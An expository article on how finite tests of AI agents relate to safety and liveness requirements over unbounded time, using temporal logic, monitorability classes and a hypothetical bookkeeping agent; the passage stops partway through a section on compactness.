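# Finite Tests and Safety Requirements over Unbounded Time

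## Runs, tests and requirements without an end date

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, such as those for looking up a record, running a program or sending a payment. People usually evaluate an agent before relying on it, by running it on test tasks for a limited number of steps. Their requirements, however, often have no end date. For example, a rule that the agent must never delete the backups applies for as long as the agent is in use. If an agent has passed every test of 1,000 steps, what can we conclude about step 1,001, step one million, and every step after that?

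Computer scientists faced this question in the 1970s with programs that are meant to keep running, such as operating systems. Most earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute an output and halt. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed what became linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for stating how continuously running programs must behave over time. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport later described the two as generalizations of what Robert Floyd had shown how to prove about halting programs, namely that they stop only with a correct result and that they do stop.

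"Safety" in this sense is narrower than in everyday speech and has little to do with how bad the outcome is. A rule that an agent never use a semicolon is a safety property, while a rule that it eventually report a gas leak is a liveness property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses "safety property" more broadly, for any temporal-logic formula that an agent's plan must satisfy. Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness is the useful one for testers because it bears on whether a finite observation can ever show a violation.

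### A run and its several lengths

Suppose a firm wants a bookkeeping agent to handle its invoices. At each step the agent makes one tool call to open an invoice, search the ledger, ask a manager to approve a bill, record the manager's reply, or pay. It must never pay without a recorded approval. The firm's testers ran it 3,000 times, for 1,000 steps each, and saw no violation. The runs were independent, meaning that nothing in one could affect another.

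A *run* is one execution of a system. Pnueli modelled a system as a set of possible states, a relation that specifies which states can follow each state, and an initial state. An execution is then a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a run without end is an infinite sequence. The bookkeeping agent's state includes the ledger, the language model's input text, and any replies from the bank and the managers. More than one state can usually come next, because the model's output may be partly random and a manager may say yes or no. A great many runs can therefore start from the same state.

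A *prefix* is the finite part of a run observed so far. A *requirement*, which logicians call a property, is a condition that sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It applies to the whole run, including everything after the prefix.

The *evaluation horizon*, H, is the number of steps for which testers observe each test run, here 1,000. The *deployment length*, T, is the number of steps, or of runs, over which the requirement must hold in use, and it may be infinite. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a verifier who picks a finite horizon can efficiently decide safety up to that horizon, and argues that no oversight procedure of finite power can certify safety without a horizon. The first result helps the firm only if T does not exceed H.

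"Length" can mean the number of steps in a run, the number of runs, or the time on the calendar. The firm's testers watched three million steps, but in 3,000 separate runs of 1,000 steps each, so they never saw what happens after step 1,000. Watching a single run of three million steps would have taught them something quite different. If the ledger grows until the model can no longer read all of it at once, and the trouble begins at step 40,000, then no number of 1,000-step runs will show it. For reasons like this, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks deliberately vary the horizon and report how performance falls as it grows.

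Neither of the other two lengths determines calendar time. An agent that makes one call a second completes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes and a million in about eleven and a half days. At one call a minute, a million steps take nearly two years. The firm's suppliers, staff and software will change over those two years, and the step count does not reflect those changes.

Readers of AI evaluations are likely to meet another meaning of "horizon". The time-horizon metrics popularized by the evaluation organization METR measure how long a task an agent can complete at a given reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that the length of a task is the time a human would need for it. A two-hour time horizon therefore gives no value for H, because the agent might finish the two-hour task in 30 tool calls or in 600.

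### Reading a requirement in temporal logic

LTL gives these requirements an exact form. It numbers the moments of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains these moments as the successive states of a running computer system. The first 1,000 steps fall at times 0 to 999, so the 1,001st step falls at time 1,000. The letter *p* stands for any statement that is true or false at a single moment, and the arrow means "if … then".

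| Formula | Read aloud | For the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,p$ | "Always *p*": *p* is true now and at every later moment | At every step, any payment has a recorded approval |
| $F\,p$ | "Eventually *p*": *p* is true now or at some later moment | At some step the agent closes the accounts |
| $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{answer})$ | "Always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer" | Every invoice that arrives gets a decision sooner or later |
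| $G_{<k}\,p$ | "Always *p*, within the first *k* steps" | At each of the first *k* steps, any payment has a recorded approval |

Pnueli counts the present as part of the future, so an answer in the same step as the request satisfies the third formula. The formula sets no deadline, so a run in which an invoice has waited 900,000 steps for a decision has not yet violated it. Pnueli had in mind operating systems, which should respond to every incoming request, and he set aside whether the response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. In *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi uses nearly the same formula as his example of liveness. His example of safety is that two processes are never both in the part of their code that only one may occupy at a time.

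The fourth formula comes from MLTL, a relative of LTL that engineers use for aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, explain that every requirement in this logic applies for the length of a mission, which the engineers know in advance, such as half an hour for a drone whose battery lasts that long. The bounds are whole numbers of time units, and the engineer decides whether a unit is a clock tick or a second. The paper writes each bound as an interval that includes both endpoints, so "from 0 to 10" contains eleven moments, not ten. If $p$ holds at every step of a 1,000-step run, that run satisfies the fourth formula, $G_{<1000}\,p$, but it could still violate the first, $G\,p$, at time 1,000 or later.

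LTL also has operators for "next" and "until". A formula with "next" can require the agent to verify a tool's output in the step right after the call, an example from Dantas and colleagues. A formula with "until" can require a message to stay unmarked until its acknowledgment arrives.

The firm's rule needs only the first pattern. Let *pay* be true at a step when the agent makes a payment, and let *approved* be true when the ledger already holds an approval for that payment. The rule is then

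$$G(\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{approved}).$$

Rules of this form are common in work on agents. Dantas and colleagues use "no access without authentication" as their first illustration of LTL. The specification language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a "Before" rule, which allows a tool call only if another, such as a login check, took place at an earlier step. In *MENTOR* (2026), a travel agent must check the distance before it books a train or a flight, and the booking must eventually succeed. The requirement to succeed matters because an agent that never does anything satisfies every "never" rule. A bookkeeping agent that made no payments in any of its 3,000 runs would have passed the firm's test, so the strength of the firm's result depends on how many payments the runs contained.

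When a run is supposed to stop, the symbols have slightly different meanings. Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence and use a finite-trace version of LTL, in which "eventually" means before the run ends. *MENTOR* likewise requires a successful booking before termination. If the firm stops a run at 1,000 steps with an invoice still waiting, the run violates the finite version of the response rule, but the same 1,000 steps violate no rule if they are only the start of a longer run.

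The firm can also make mistakes when writing the formula. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, a tool that uses language models to translate English requirements into LTL was accurate 44.4% of the time, and 86.11% when it could clear up ambiguities interactively. If the formula is mistranslated, the firm can't determine whether the agent obeys the intended rule by testing against that formula, however many tests it runs.

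### Refutations, certificates and statistical bounds

An evaluation can refute a safety claim by finding a violation. If the agent pays an unapproved bill at step 412 of one run, the claim that it never does so is false, even if the other 2,999 runs contain no violation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, and points out that the step number is enough evidence of a violation, because anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. If an agent's behaviour is partly random, a rerun may not reproduce the violation, so a faithful log of the original run has to serve as the evidence.

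The assumptions are correspondingly few. The log must be accurate, the formula must match the rule, and the test must not create a situation that cannot arise in use, such as a fake ledger that loses approvals the real one would keep. Testers can pick cases likely to break the rule instead of choosing at random. For example, they can use the curated "dangerous chains" of actions that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions as a practical alternative to exhaustive testing.

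A *certificate* establishes that no violation is possible. Lamport gave an early example for two processes that share a buffer, one putting messages in and the other taking them out. He proved that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, whatever order their steps occur in and however long they run. The proof relies on a description of the program and an explicit assumption that reading or setting certain variables is an indivisible operation, so it does not apply to a machine where that assumption is false. In general, a certificate needs an accurate description of the running system and its surroundings, a formula that captures the rule, and a sound argument that the formula follows from the description.

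Clean tests could in principle certify a requirement that stops at step 1,000, if the testers tried every possible run of that length. Lamport had already observed that the enormous number of execution sequences makes exhaustive testing impossible for programs with several processes, and the problem is worse for agents. The testers tried 3,000 runs, but even if the bookkeeping agent had only two options at each step, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible runs of 1,000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

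Finite tests may be unable to show that a program meets a requirement with no end date, even if the program has only one possible run. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. The program passed all his tests, which ran for 10 to a million steps. It would have passed far longer ones too, because the conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. He compares this kind of checking to a smoke alarm, because only a failed test is conclusive.

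Few certificates exist so far for agents built on language models. The verified systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and the reviewers consider open-ended plans of 50 to 500 or more actions beyond existing methods. Monitoring an agent as it runs gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches. The firm's test runs, at 1,000 steps, are already longer than anything these methods cover.

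The firm's testers can at best establish a *statistical bound*, which is a claim, at some level of confidence, that violations are rarer than some rate. At 95% confidence, this means that if the true rate were as high as the stated one, a test of this size would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no violations. The bound allows for some violations, and it needs assumptions that a refutation does not. The test runs must resemble a random draw from the runs that will occur in use, with the same mix of invoices, the same tools and the same model version. They must also be independent, because 3,000 runs that all inherit one lucky ledger entry are closer to a single observation than to 3,000. Whatever checks the runs must catch the violations in them. The rate here is measured in violations per run of 1,000 steps, counted from a fresh start.

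### Three proposed deployments

The firm has its clean result and three proposals for using the agent.

Under deployment A, the agent does 1,000 separate runs a year, and the firm stops each one at 1,000 steps, so no run goes past H. T is 1,000 runs for the first year, but if the firm keeps renewing the arrangement, T would reach 10,000 runs after ten years, more than three times as many as the testers observed. The runs also have to be separate in the same sense that the test runs were independent, which depends on what the agent can read from earlier runs.

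Deployment B is one continuous run of a million steps, which is as many as A takes in a year and a third of the number the testers watched. All but B's first 1,000 steps come later in a run than any step in the test.

Deployment C is a run with no end date, so T is infinite. The requirement is $G(\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{approved})$, with no *k*.

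## Which requirements a finite record can settle

Before the firm runs another test, it can work out what a test could show. For some requirements, a log of 1,000 steps can establish that the run complied. For others, the log can only reveal a violation, and for some, no log of any length can do either. Which case applies depends on how the requirement is worded and what the log records, not on the quality of the agent.

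### Safety and liveness as sets of runs

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a requirement as the set of all infinite runs that it accepts. A run that halts is made infinite by repeating its last state forever. A system meets the requirement if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

Let $P$ be the requirement, $\sigma$ an infinite run and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ steps. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

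$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing can put it right. The steps up to that point form a *bad prefix*. When the agent pays an unapproved bill at step 412, the first 412 steps are a bad prefix, because a later approval does not change the fact that the ledger held none at the time.

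$P$ is a liveness property if every finite prefix $\alpha$ has some acceptable continuation:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

The requirement "at some step the agent closes the accounts" is a liveness property, because an agent that has done nothing for 900,000 steps may still close them at the next step.

Under the two definitions, a forbidden event has to happen at an identifiable step, but the required good thing may be spread over the whole run. Alpern and Schneider's example is freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. A requirement that something good happen by a deadline is a safety property. For example, "Every invoice gets a decision within 50 steps" is a safety property because an invoice still undecided after its 50 steps makes a bad prefix.

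Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with observing that safety and liveness correspond to closed and dense sets in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits. Two runs are near each other if they agree for a long time before they first differ. Each basic open set contains all the runs that share a given prefix, so a 1,000-step test log corresponds to the set of all runs that begin with those 1,000 steps. An open set is a union of basic open sets, and a closed set is the complement of an open set. A set is therefore closed exactly when every run outside it has a prefix that no run in the set shares, which is the definition of safety. A dense set has a member in every basic open set, so every prefix can be extended to a run in the set, which is the definition of liveness.

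An agent could close the accounts at step 10 in one run, step 100 in another, step 1,000 in a third, and so on, staying idle until then. These runs agree with the permanently idle run for longer and longer, so the idle run is their limit. They all satisfy "at some step the agent closes the accounts", but their limit does not, so the set of runs that satisfy this requirement is not closed. By contrast, a limit of runs without unapproved payments can't contain an unapproved payment, because the payment would occur at a particular step, and runs that match the limit through that step would contain it too.

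### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Suppose the agent must not make payments until a manager has confirmed the bank details, and the manager must confirm them at some step. The ban on early payments is a safety property, and the requirement that the manager confirm the details is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property.

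The proof is short when we put it in terms of prefixes. Let $\overline{P}$, the closure of $P$, be the set of runs that have no bad prefix for $P$. It is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ be the set of runs that are either in $P$ or outside $\overline{P}$. A run that is in both $\overline{P}$ and $L$ must be in $P$, so

$$P = \overline{P} \cap L.$$

It remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation of a prefix is in $P$, it is also in $L$. If no continuation is in $P$, the prefix is bad, so every continuation lies outside $\overline{P}$ and therefore in $L$.

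$P$ and $\overline{P}$ therefore have exactly the same bad prefixes, so any definite failure that a finite test finds is a failure of the safety part. No finite test can detect a violation of the liveness part. When a requirement combines the two, like the rule in *MENTOR* that the travel agent check the distance first and eventually book, the firm should write out the safety part separately and test that.

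How the firm splits the rule matters, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the system has more than one possible state. The firm could replace its payment rule with two others: "either no unapproved payment ever occurs, or from some step on the agent only waits" and "either no unapproved payment ever occurs, or from some step on the agent only reads the ledger". Together they are equivalent to the original rule, because an agent can't end up both only waiting and only reading. No test could refute either rule alone, since after an unapproved payment the agent might still settle into waiting or reading forever.

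### Three verdicts

A monitoring tool needs to report a verdict after each step. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart introduced the logic LTL₃, which uses the formulas of LTL but has three verdicts for a finite prefix. The verdict is *true* if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, *false* if every infinite continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) treat "?" as the absence of an answer, not as a third truth value. They call a prefix *definitive* for a requirement if all its infinite continuations satisfy that requirement. A prefix that is definitive for the requirement is a good prefix, and one that is definitive for its negation is a bad prefix. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that once a monitor has output *true* or *false*, no later observation can change the verdict.

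One way to compute the verdicts is *formula progression*, which rewrites the requirement after each step into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. "The agent closes the accounts at some step" stays the same until the agent closes them, and then becomes *true*. "No unapproved payment in the first 1,000 steps" becomes "no unapproved payment in the next 999" after one compliant step, then 998 after another, and becomes *true* after the last. The firm's actual rule, $G(\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{approved})$, becomes *false* after a violation but stays the same after a compliant step, so after 1,000 compliant steps the rest of the run must still satisfy the original rule.

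Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts, provided the tool recognises every formula that is always true or always false. This condition is needed because the verdicts on the parts of a formula don't determine the verdict on the whole. For example, "at some step the agent pays, or at some step it does not pay" is true before the run begins, although each half still has the verdict "?".

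For some formulas, such as the rule that every request must eventually get an answer, the verdict is always "?". Amjad and colleagues point out that after any prefix, the run could continue with requests that nobody answers, which violates the rule, or with answers only, which satisfies it. The same is true of "infinitely often $p$", written $G\,F\,p$. If the firm requires its agent to keep backing up the ledger forever, any log, whether it records 10,000 backups or none, could be followed by infinitely many backups or by no more.

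Amjad and colleagues arrange several classes of *monitorability* between the requirements that always get a verdict and those that never do. They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. The examples in this table are adapted to the bookkeeping agent.

| Class | What finite prefixes can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Every run gets a verdict after finitely many steps | The agent logs in at its first step |
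| Safety | Every violating run gets the verdict *false* | The agent never pays without a recorded approval |
| Guarantee, or co-safety | Every satisfying run gets the verdict *true* | At some step the agent closes the accounts |
| Obligation | The requirement combines safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or" | The agent closes the accounts and never pays without approval |
| Monitorable in the sense of Bauer and colleagues | After every prefix, some continuation still brings a verdict | The agent backs up the ledger without end, or somebody shuts it down |
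| Weakly monitorable | At least one prefix brings a verdict | At its second step the agent goes read-only, or it backs up the ledger without end |
| Not monitorable | No prefix ever brings a verdict | Every invoice gets a decision sooner or later |

The strongly monitorable requirements are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. All safety and guarantee properties are obligations, and each class after that contains the one before it, up to the weakly monitorable requirements. In the read-only example, if the agent does anything except go read-only at its second step, the prefix becomes what Bauer and colleagues call *ugly*. No continuation can then lead to a verdict, so the firm has no reason to keep the monitor running.

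The firm does not have to classify its rules by hand. Programs can decide whether an LTL formula is a safety property, a liveness property or monitorable, although Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, show that the liveness question in particular can take an enormous amount of memory. (Deciding whether a given program *satisfies* the formula is a different problem, which no algorithm solves in general.)

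A requirement can also rank high in the hierarchy even though monitoring it reveals little. Diekert and colleagues take an arbitrary requirement on sequences of the letters *a* and *b*, and add a third letter, *c*, that the system never uses. The requirement is now formally monitorable, because a *c* would violate it, and a monitor with three states can detect one. They remark that it "tells us almost nothing about the language". The shutdown example in the table has the same weakness, since the monitor will never reach a verdict about the backups if nobody ever shuts the agent down.

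### What the log shows, and when it stops

All these classes are defined for a system in which anything might come next, which Bollig calls the most permissive system. A tester who knows more about the system can sometimes reach a verdict earlier. In one of Bollig's examples, a system outputs *p* for a while, then exactly one *r* or one *e* (an error), and then only *p* forever. An observer who sees the *r* knows that no error will ever occur, so a finite prefix has confirmed a "never" requirement. But this confirmation depends on the description of the system, because the observer could not have learned from the prefix alone that *r* and *e* exclude each other.

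Conversely, a log that leaves something out can make violations of a safety property undetectable. Bollig also describes a system that shows the observer only *p*, whether or not an error has occurred, so runs with and without an error look the same forever. The firm would have the same problem if its log listed payments but not approvals. The payment rule would still be a safety property of the run, but no log could reveal a violation.

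If the run itself ends, as in deployment A, the log is the whole run. Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025), in *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words*, show that among finite runs, a requirement is a safety property exactly when every prefix of an acceptable run is also acceptable. Some formulas therefore change class. For example, the rule that the agent verify each tool output in the step right after the call is a safety property for infinite runs. For finite runs, it isn't one if the logic requires the next step to exist, because a run that stops right after a call violates the rule even though one more step could have repaired it. With the weaker "next", which a run's last step satisfies automatically, the rule is a safety property again. The firm has to choose between the two versions before it counts failures, because the stronger one records a violation whenever the cutoff falls right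 after a call.

A tester may want some answer even where LTL₃ gives none. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) compares two seven-step logs against the rule that every request eventually gets a grant. In the first log, requests come at steps 1 and 4, and only the first gets a grant, at step 3. In the second, requests come at steps 1, 4 and 7, with grants at steps 3 and 6. Both logs violate the rule if we treat them as complete runs, and LTL₃ returns "?" for both. An engineer would suspect a bug only in the first, because in the second each earlier grant came two steps after its request, and the log ends before the last request has had time to get one.

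Bartocci and colleagues turn this suspicion into a procedure that predicts a violation if the current wait is longer than the longest wait so far. Applied to the firm's agent, it would flag an invoice that has waited 200 steps when no earlier one waited more than 40. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the future resembling the past, and the next step could prove it wrong. Other schemes are less reasonable. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that goes on and off forever and must be on infinitely often. One variant of LTL for monitoring gives the provisional verdict *true* if the light is on when the log stops and *false* if it is off.

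### One bound for all runs

The *alphabet* is the set of symbols that a step of the log can show. If it is finite, any requirement that gets a verdict on every run has a fixed test length that suffices for all runs. With an infinite alphabet, some runs could take so much longer than others that no fixed length would suffice.

**Theorem.** Suppose that the alphabet is finite and that every infinite sequence of its symbols has a finite prefix that settles whether the requirement is satisfied. Then there is a single number $k$ such that the first $k$ steps settle the requirement on every run.

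To prove it, suppose that no such $k$ exists. Then there are arbitrarily long unsettled prefixes, all of which extend the empty prefix. Only finitely many symbols can come next. If each of them led to unsettled extensions only up to some maximum length, the largest of these maxima would limit them all, but there is no such limit. So at least one symbol leads to arbitrarily long unsettled extensions. We choose it as the first step and repeat the argument for each later step, which gives an infinite run. Every prefix of this run has unsettled extensions, so it is itself unsettled, because a settled prefix stays settled when extended. This contradicts the assumption that every run settles. The argument that a tree with arbitrarily long paths and finitely many branches at each point has an infinite path is known as König's lemma. Topologists express the same fact by calling the space of runs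 compact, a notion related to, but different from, the compactness of a logic.

*On bounded specifications* (2001) states the result in topological terms. Over a finite alphabet, the sets of runs that are both open and closed are exactly the bounded sets, for which a prefix of bounded length decides membership. These are the requirements that are both safety and co-safety properties. For requirements written as automata or temporal logic formulas, the paper also shows how to find a bound and translate the requirement into a bounded version of LTL.

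Conversely, if a log of some fixed length is enough to confirm or refute a requirement on every run, then that length is a bound. Bounded requirements are therefore the only ones that a test of fixed length can always settle. For deployment A, "no unapproved payment in the first 1,000 steps" has the bound $k = 1{,}000$, and the firm's logs settle it for each run they cover. For B the bound is a million, so a 1,000-step log can refute the requirement but can't confirm it. The requirement for C has no bound.

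The theorem applies only if the observer eventually reaches a verdict on every sequence, including those without an error. In another of Bollig's systems, an invisible error is always followed by a visible signal, so the observer eventually learns of every error. But the delay can be any finite number of steps, so no fixed waiting time is long enough for every faulty run. The theorem doesn't apply here, even though the alphabet is finite, because in the run without an error the signal never comes and the observer never reaches a verdict. A firm therefore can't derive a test length from a vendor's assurance that problems always show up eventually.

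The alphabet must also be finite. Suppose the agent announces a whole number $n$ in its first step and is required to send a report exactly $n$ steps later. Every run settles this requirement after $n + 1$ steps. But $n$ has no upper limit, so no single $k$ works for all runs. The proof fails at the agent's first step, where each choice of $n$ has its own maximum waiting time and these infinitely many maxima have no largest member.

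Writing the number in digits, one per step, makes the alphabet finite again but doesn't restore the bound, because there is now a run in which the agent writes digits forever and never gets a verdict.

An actual log has finitely many possible entries at each step, because a language model has a finite vocabulary and its inputs and outputs have a maximum length. The bound $k$ may still be too large to be useful. If $n$ can be any number that fits in 64 bits, then $k$ is $2^{64}$ steps, which would take about 585 billion years at one step a second. To make the requirement testable, the firm would have to limit $n$ itself.

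### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements apply to sets of runs rather than to single runs. Suppose the bookkeeping agent also negotiates with suppliers and must not let one supplier learn what a rival has bid. In one run, the rival has bid $900 and the agent tells the supplier that it would accept $890. In a second run, identical except that the rival has bid $700, the agent asks for $690. Neither log shows a violation on its own, but together they show that the agent's replies depend on the rival's bid.

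In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary requirement is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it accepts or rejects the whole collection of runs that a system can produce. They give secure information flow and service level agreements as examples that no ordinary requirement can express. They also show that every hyperproperty is again the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part, with both terms suitably generalised.

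Whether a run leaks a secret can depend on what else the system might have done. Bollig's version of confidentiality, called *opacity*, requires that the observer never know that the secret event has occurred. For example, a system is opaque if the event happens either at the first step or not at all, and the observer sees the same thing in both cases. Removing the runs in which the event does not happen lets an observer who knows how the system works infer the secret immediately, although the log of the remaining run is the same as before.

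To look for leaks, the firm's testers therefore have to run the agent in pairs that differ only in the secret and compare what the supplier would see. If the agent's choices are not random, one pair with different replies refutes confidentiality. If they are random, the testers must either fix the random numbers or compare how often each reply occurs over many runs. Matching replies in one pair do not show that other pairs would match.

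A log of one run can't settle a requirement on an average, whether the average is taken over all runs or over time within one run. A service level agreement may require that the agent decide on an invoice within 50 steps on average over all runs. A single run that takes 400 steps doesn't violate this, since it may be an outlier. Another requirement may be that, within one run, the share of invoices the agent misfiles tend to less than 1%. Each run either meets this requirement or doesn't, but any finite log could be the start of a run that meets it or of one that doesn't. If the agent misfiles 100 of the first 1,000 invoices, its error rate is 10%. After another 99,000 invoices without a mistake, the rate is 0.1%, and it keeps falling if the agent makes no more mistakes. An agent that files the first 1,000 correctly could also misfile every invoice after that.

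### The same classes in the theory of inquiry

The same classes appear in the philosophy of science, where a scientist sees an ever longer finite sequence of data and wants to know whether a hypothesis about the whole sequence is true. Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) classifies hypotheses by what a method of inquiry can achieve. A hypothesis is verifiable if some method always announces its truth after finitely many observations when it is true, and never does so when it is false. It is refutable if the same holds for its falsity, and decidable if it is both. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets, refutable ones to closed sets, and decidable ones to sets that are both open and closed.

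"The agent never makes an unapproved payment" is therefore refutable but not verifiable, like a universal law of nature.

Kelly also considered methods that may revise their answers. For the requirement that backups go on without end, an observer could answer "yes" at each step with a new backup and "no" at each step without one. If the backups ever stop, the answers settle on "no", which is correct, but nobody can tell when they have settled, since another backup may always come. A firm that has to decide by a fixed date whether to deploy the agent can't use this guarantee.

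These definitions are too strict for random data. The firm's 3,000 clean runs are logically compatible with any violation rate below 100%, so deduction from the data rules out almost nothing. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), Konstantin Genin and Kelly replaced the requirement of certainty with limits on the probability of error. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for any error level we choose, some test has at most that chance of accepting the hypothesis when it is false, and a chance approaching 1 of accepting it when it is true, as the sample grows. They proved that, under mild conditions, the statistically verifiable hypotheses are again exactly the open sets, this time in a standard topology on probability distributions.

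"The violation rate is below 1%" is open in this sense, because if the true rate is below 1%, all sufficiently close rates are too. Enough independent runs can verify it. However many clean runs the firm collects, it can't verify "the violation rate is zero", which is not open, because some positive rates are small enough that a clean record would still have been likely.

### Rewording a requirement so that a test can settle it

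Only bounded requirements always get an answer from a test of fixed length, so the firm may want to replace some of its rules with bounded ones. The bounded rule is often closer to what people meant. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some unspecified number of steps", and that a system that meets a liveness requirement is often unacceptable unless its waiting time has a limit.

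The firm must specify the maximum wait as a number. "There is some limit on how long an invoice waits" is as untestable as "every invoice gets a decision eventually", because after any observed wait the limit might be longer. "Every invoice gets a decision within 100 steps" is a safety property, which a test can refute. For a test to be able to confirm it too, the firm must also restrict it to a finite part of the run, such as invoices that arrive in the first 900 steps. A 1,000-step log is then long enough to show whether the requirement was met.

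The table applies this to ten requirements. A test fails if the testers find anything missing or forbidden in the 1,000-step log of one run, and passes otherwise. For deployments B and C, the run continues after the log stops.

| Requirement | Class | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Bounded rewording | What the rewording loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in at its first step | Bounded (safety and guarantee) | This run complies, whatever follows | This run violates the rule, whatever follows | None needed | Nothing |
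| The agent never pays without a recorded approval | Safety | No violation so far | A permanent violation | No such payment in the first 1,000 steps | All later payments |
| Every invoice gets a decision within 100 steps | Safety | No late decision so far | A permanent violation | The same, for invoices that arrive in the first 900 steps | All later invoices |
| At some step the agent closes the accounts | Guarantee, also liveness | This run complies, whatever follows | Only that the accounts are still open | The agent closes them within 1,000 steps | Tolerance for a run that closes them at step 1,001 |
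| No payment until a manager confirms the bank details, and a manager does confirm them | Guarantee | This run complies, whatever follows | A permanent violation if a payment came first; otherwise only a wait | The same, with confirmation within 1,000 steps | Tolerance for a slow manager |
| Every invoice gets a decision sooner or later | Liveness, not monitorable | No invoice is waiting now | Only that an invoice is waiting | A decision within 100 steps for invoices that arrive in the first 900 | Tolerance for late decisions, and all later invoices |
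| The agent backs up the ledger without end | Liveness, not monitorable | Backups have occurred so far | Only a gap in the backups | A backup in each of the first ten blocks of 100 steps | Freedom to choose the schedule, and all later backups |
| From some step on, the agent makes no formatting errors | Liveness, not monitorable | No recent errors | Only that errors have occurred | No errors from step 501 to step 1,000 | Tolerance for an agent that improves more slowly, and all later errors |
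| Replies to a supplier do not depend on a rival's bid | Hyperproperty | Nothing, without a second run to compare | A leak, if two runs differ only in the bid and a non-random agent replies differently | Replies match for 1,000 steps in each of 50 listed pairs of runs | All other bids, and all later replies |
| In the long run the agent misfiles less than 1% of invoices | Long-run average, not monitorable | The error rate so far | The error rate so far | The agent misfiles less than 1% of the invoices it files in the first 1,000 steps | Tolerance for a bad start, and all later errors |

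## What temporal logic over the natural numbers cannot infer or express

We can write the log of a compliant 1,000-step run as 1,000 statements in LTL. Let $p$ be the firm's rule at a single moment, $\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{approved}$, and $X$ the "next" operator, so that $X^n p$ means that $p$ holds at time $n$. The log then contains $p, X p, X^2 p, \ldots, X^{999} p$. The firm wants to conclude $G\,p$. How many such statements would it need?

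If the firm had the statement for every $n$, the conclusion would follow, because every moment of a run is time $n$ for some natural number $n$. In symbols,

$$\{p,\; X p,\; X^2 p,\; \dots\} \models G\,p,$$

where $\models$ means that every run that satisfies everything on the left also satisfies the right. But no finite part of the left side is enough. To prove this, add "eventually not $p$", which is the negation of $G\,p$:

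$$\Gamma = \{p,\; X p,\; X^2 p,\; \dots\} \cup \{F\,\neg p\}.$$

No run satisfies all of $\Gamma$, because the violation would have to occur at some time $n$, and $X^n p$ rules it out. But each finite part of $\Gamma$ has a run that satisfies it. A finite part contains only finitely many test results, so one of them has the largest $n$. A run that complies through time $n$ and contains an unapproved payment at time $n+1$ satisfies that part. For the firm's log, $n$ is 999, and the run first goes wrong at step 1,001. A longer log would still allow a first violation after its last entry.

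A logic is *compact* if a set of statements can all be true together whenever every finite subset can. $\Gamma$ shows that LTL is not compact. *A Propositional Linear Time Logic with Time Flow Isomorphic to ω²* (Marinković, Ognjanović and colleagues, 2013) uses the same argument for a logic whose time consists of infinitely many copies of the natural numbers, one after another. *On Languages and a Strictly Positive Fragment of Linear Temporal Logic* (Acevedo, 2024) gives a conditional version, in which each premise has the form "if $\varphi$ holds now, $\psi$ holds $n$ steps later". For a firm that tests its agent only from a clean ledger, this version means that finitely many results don't imply "always", even for runs that start from a clean ledger.

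### Where the failure comes from

The test results themselves are not to blame. Each one is a safety formula, and sets of safety formulas do obey compactness.

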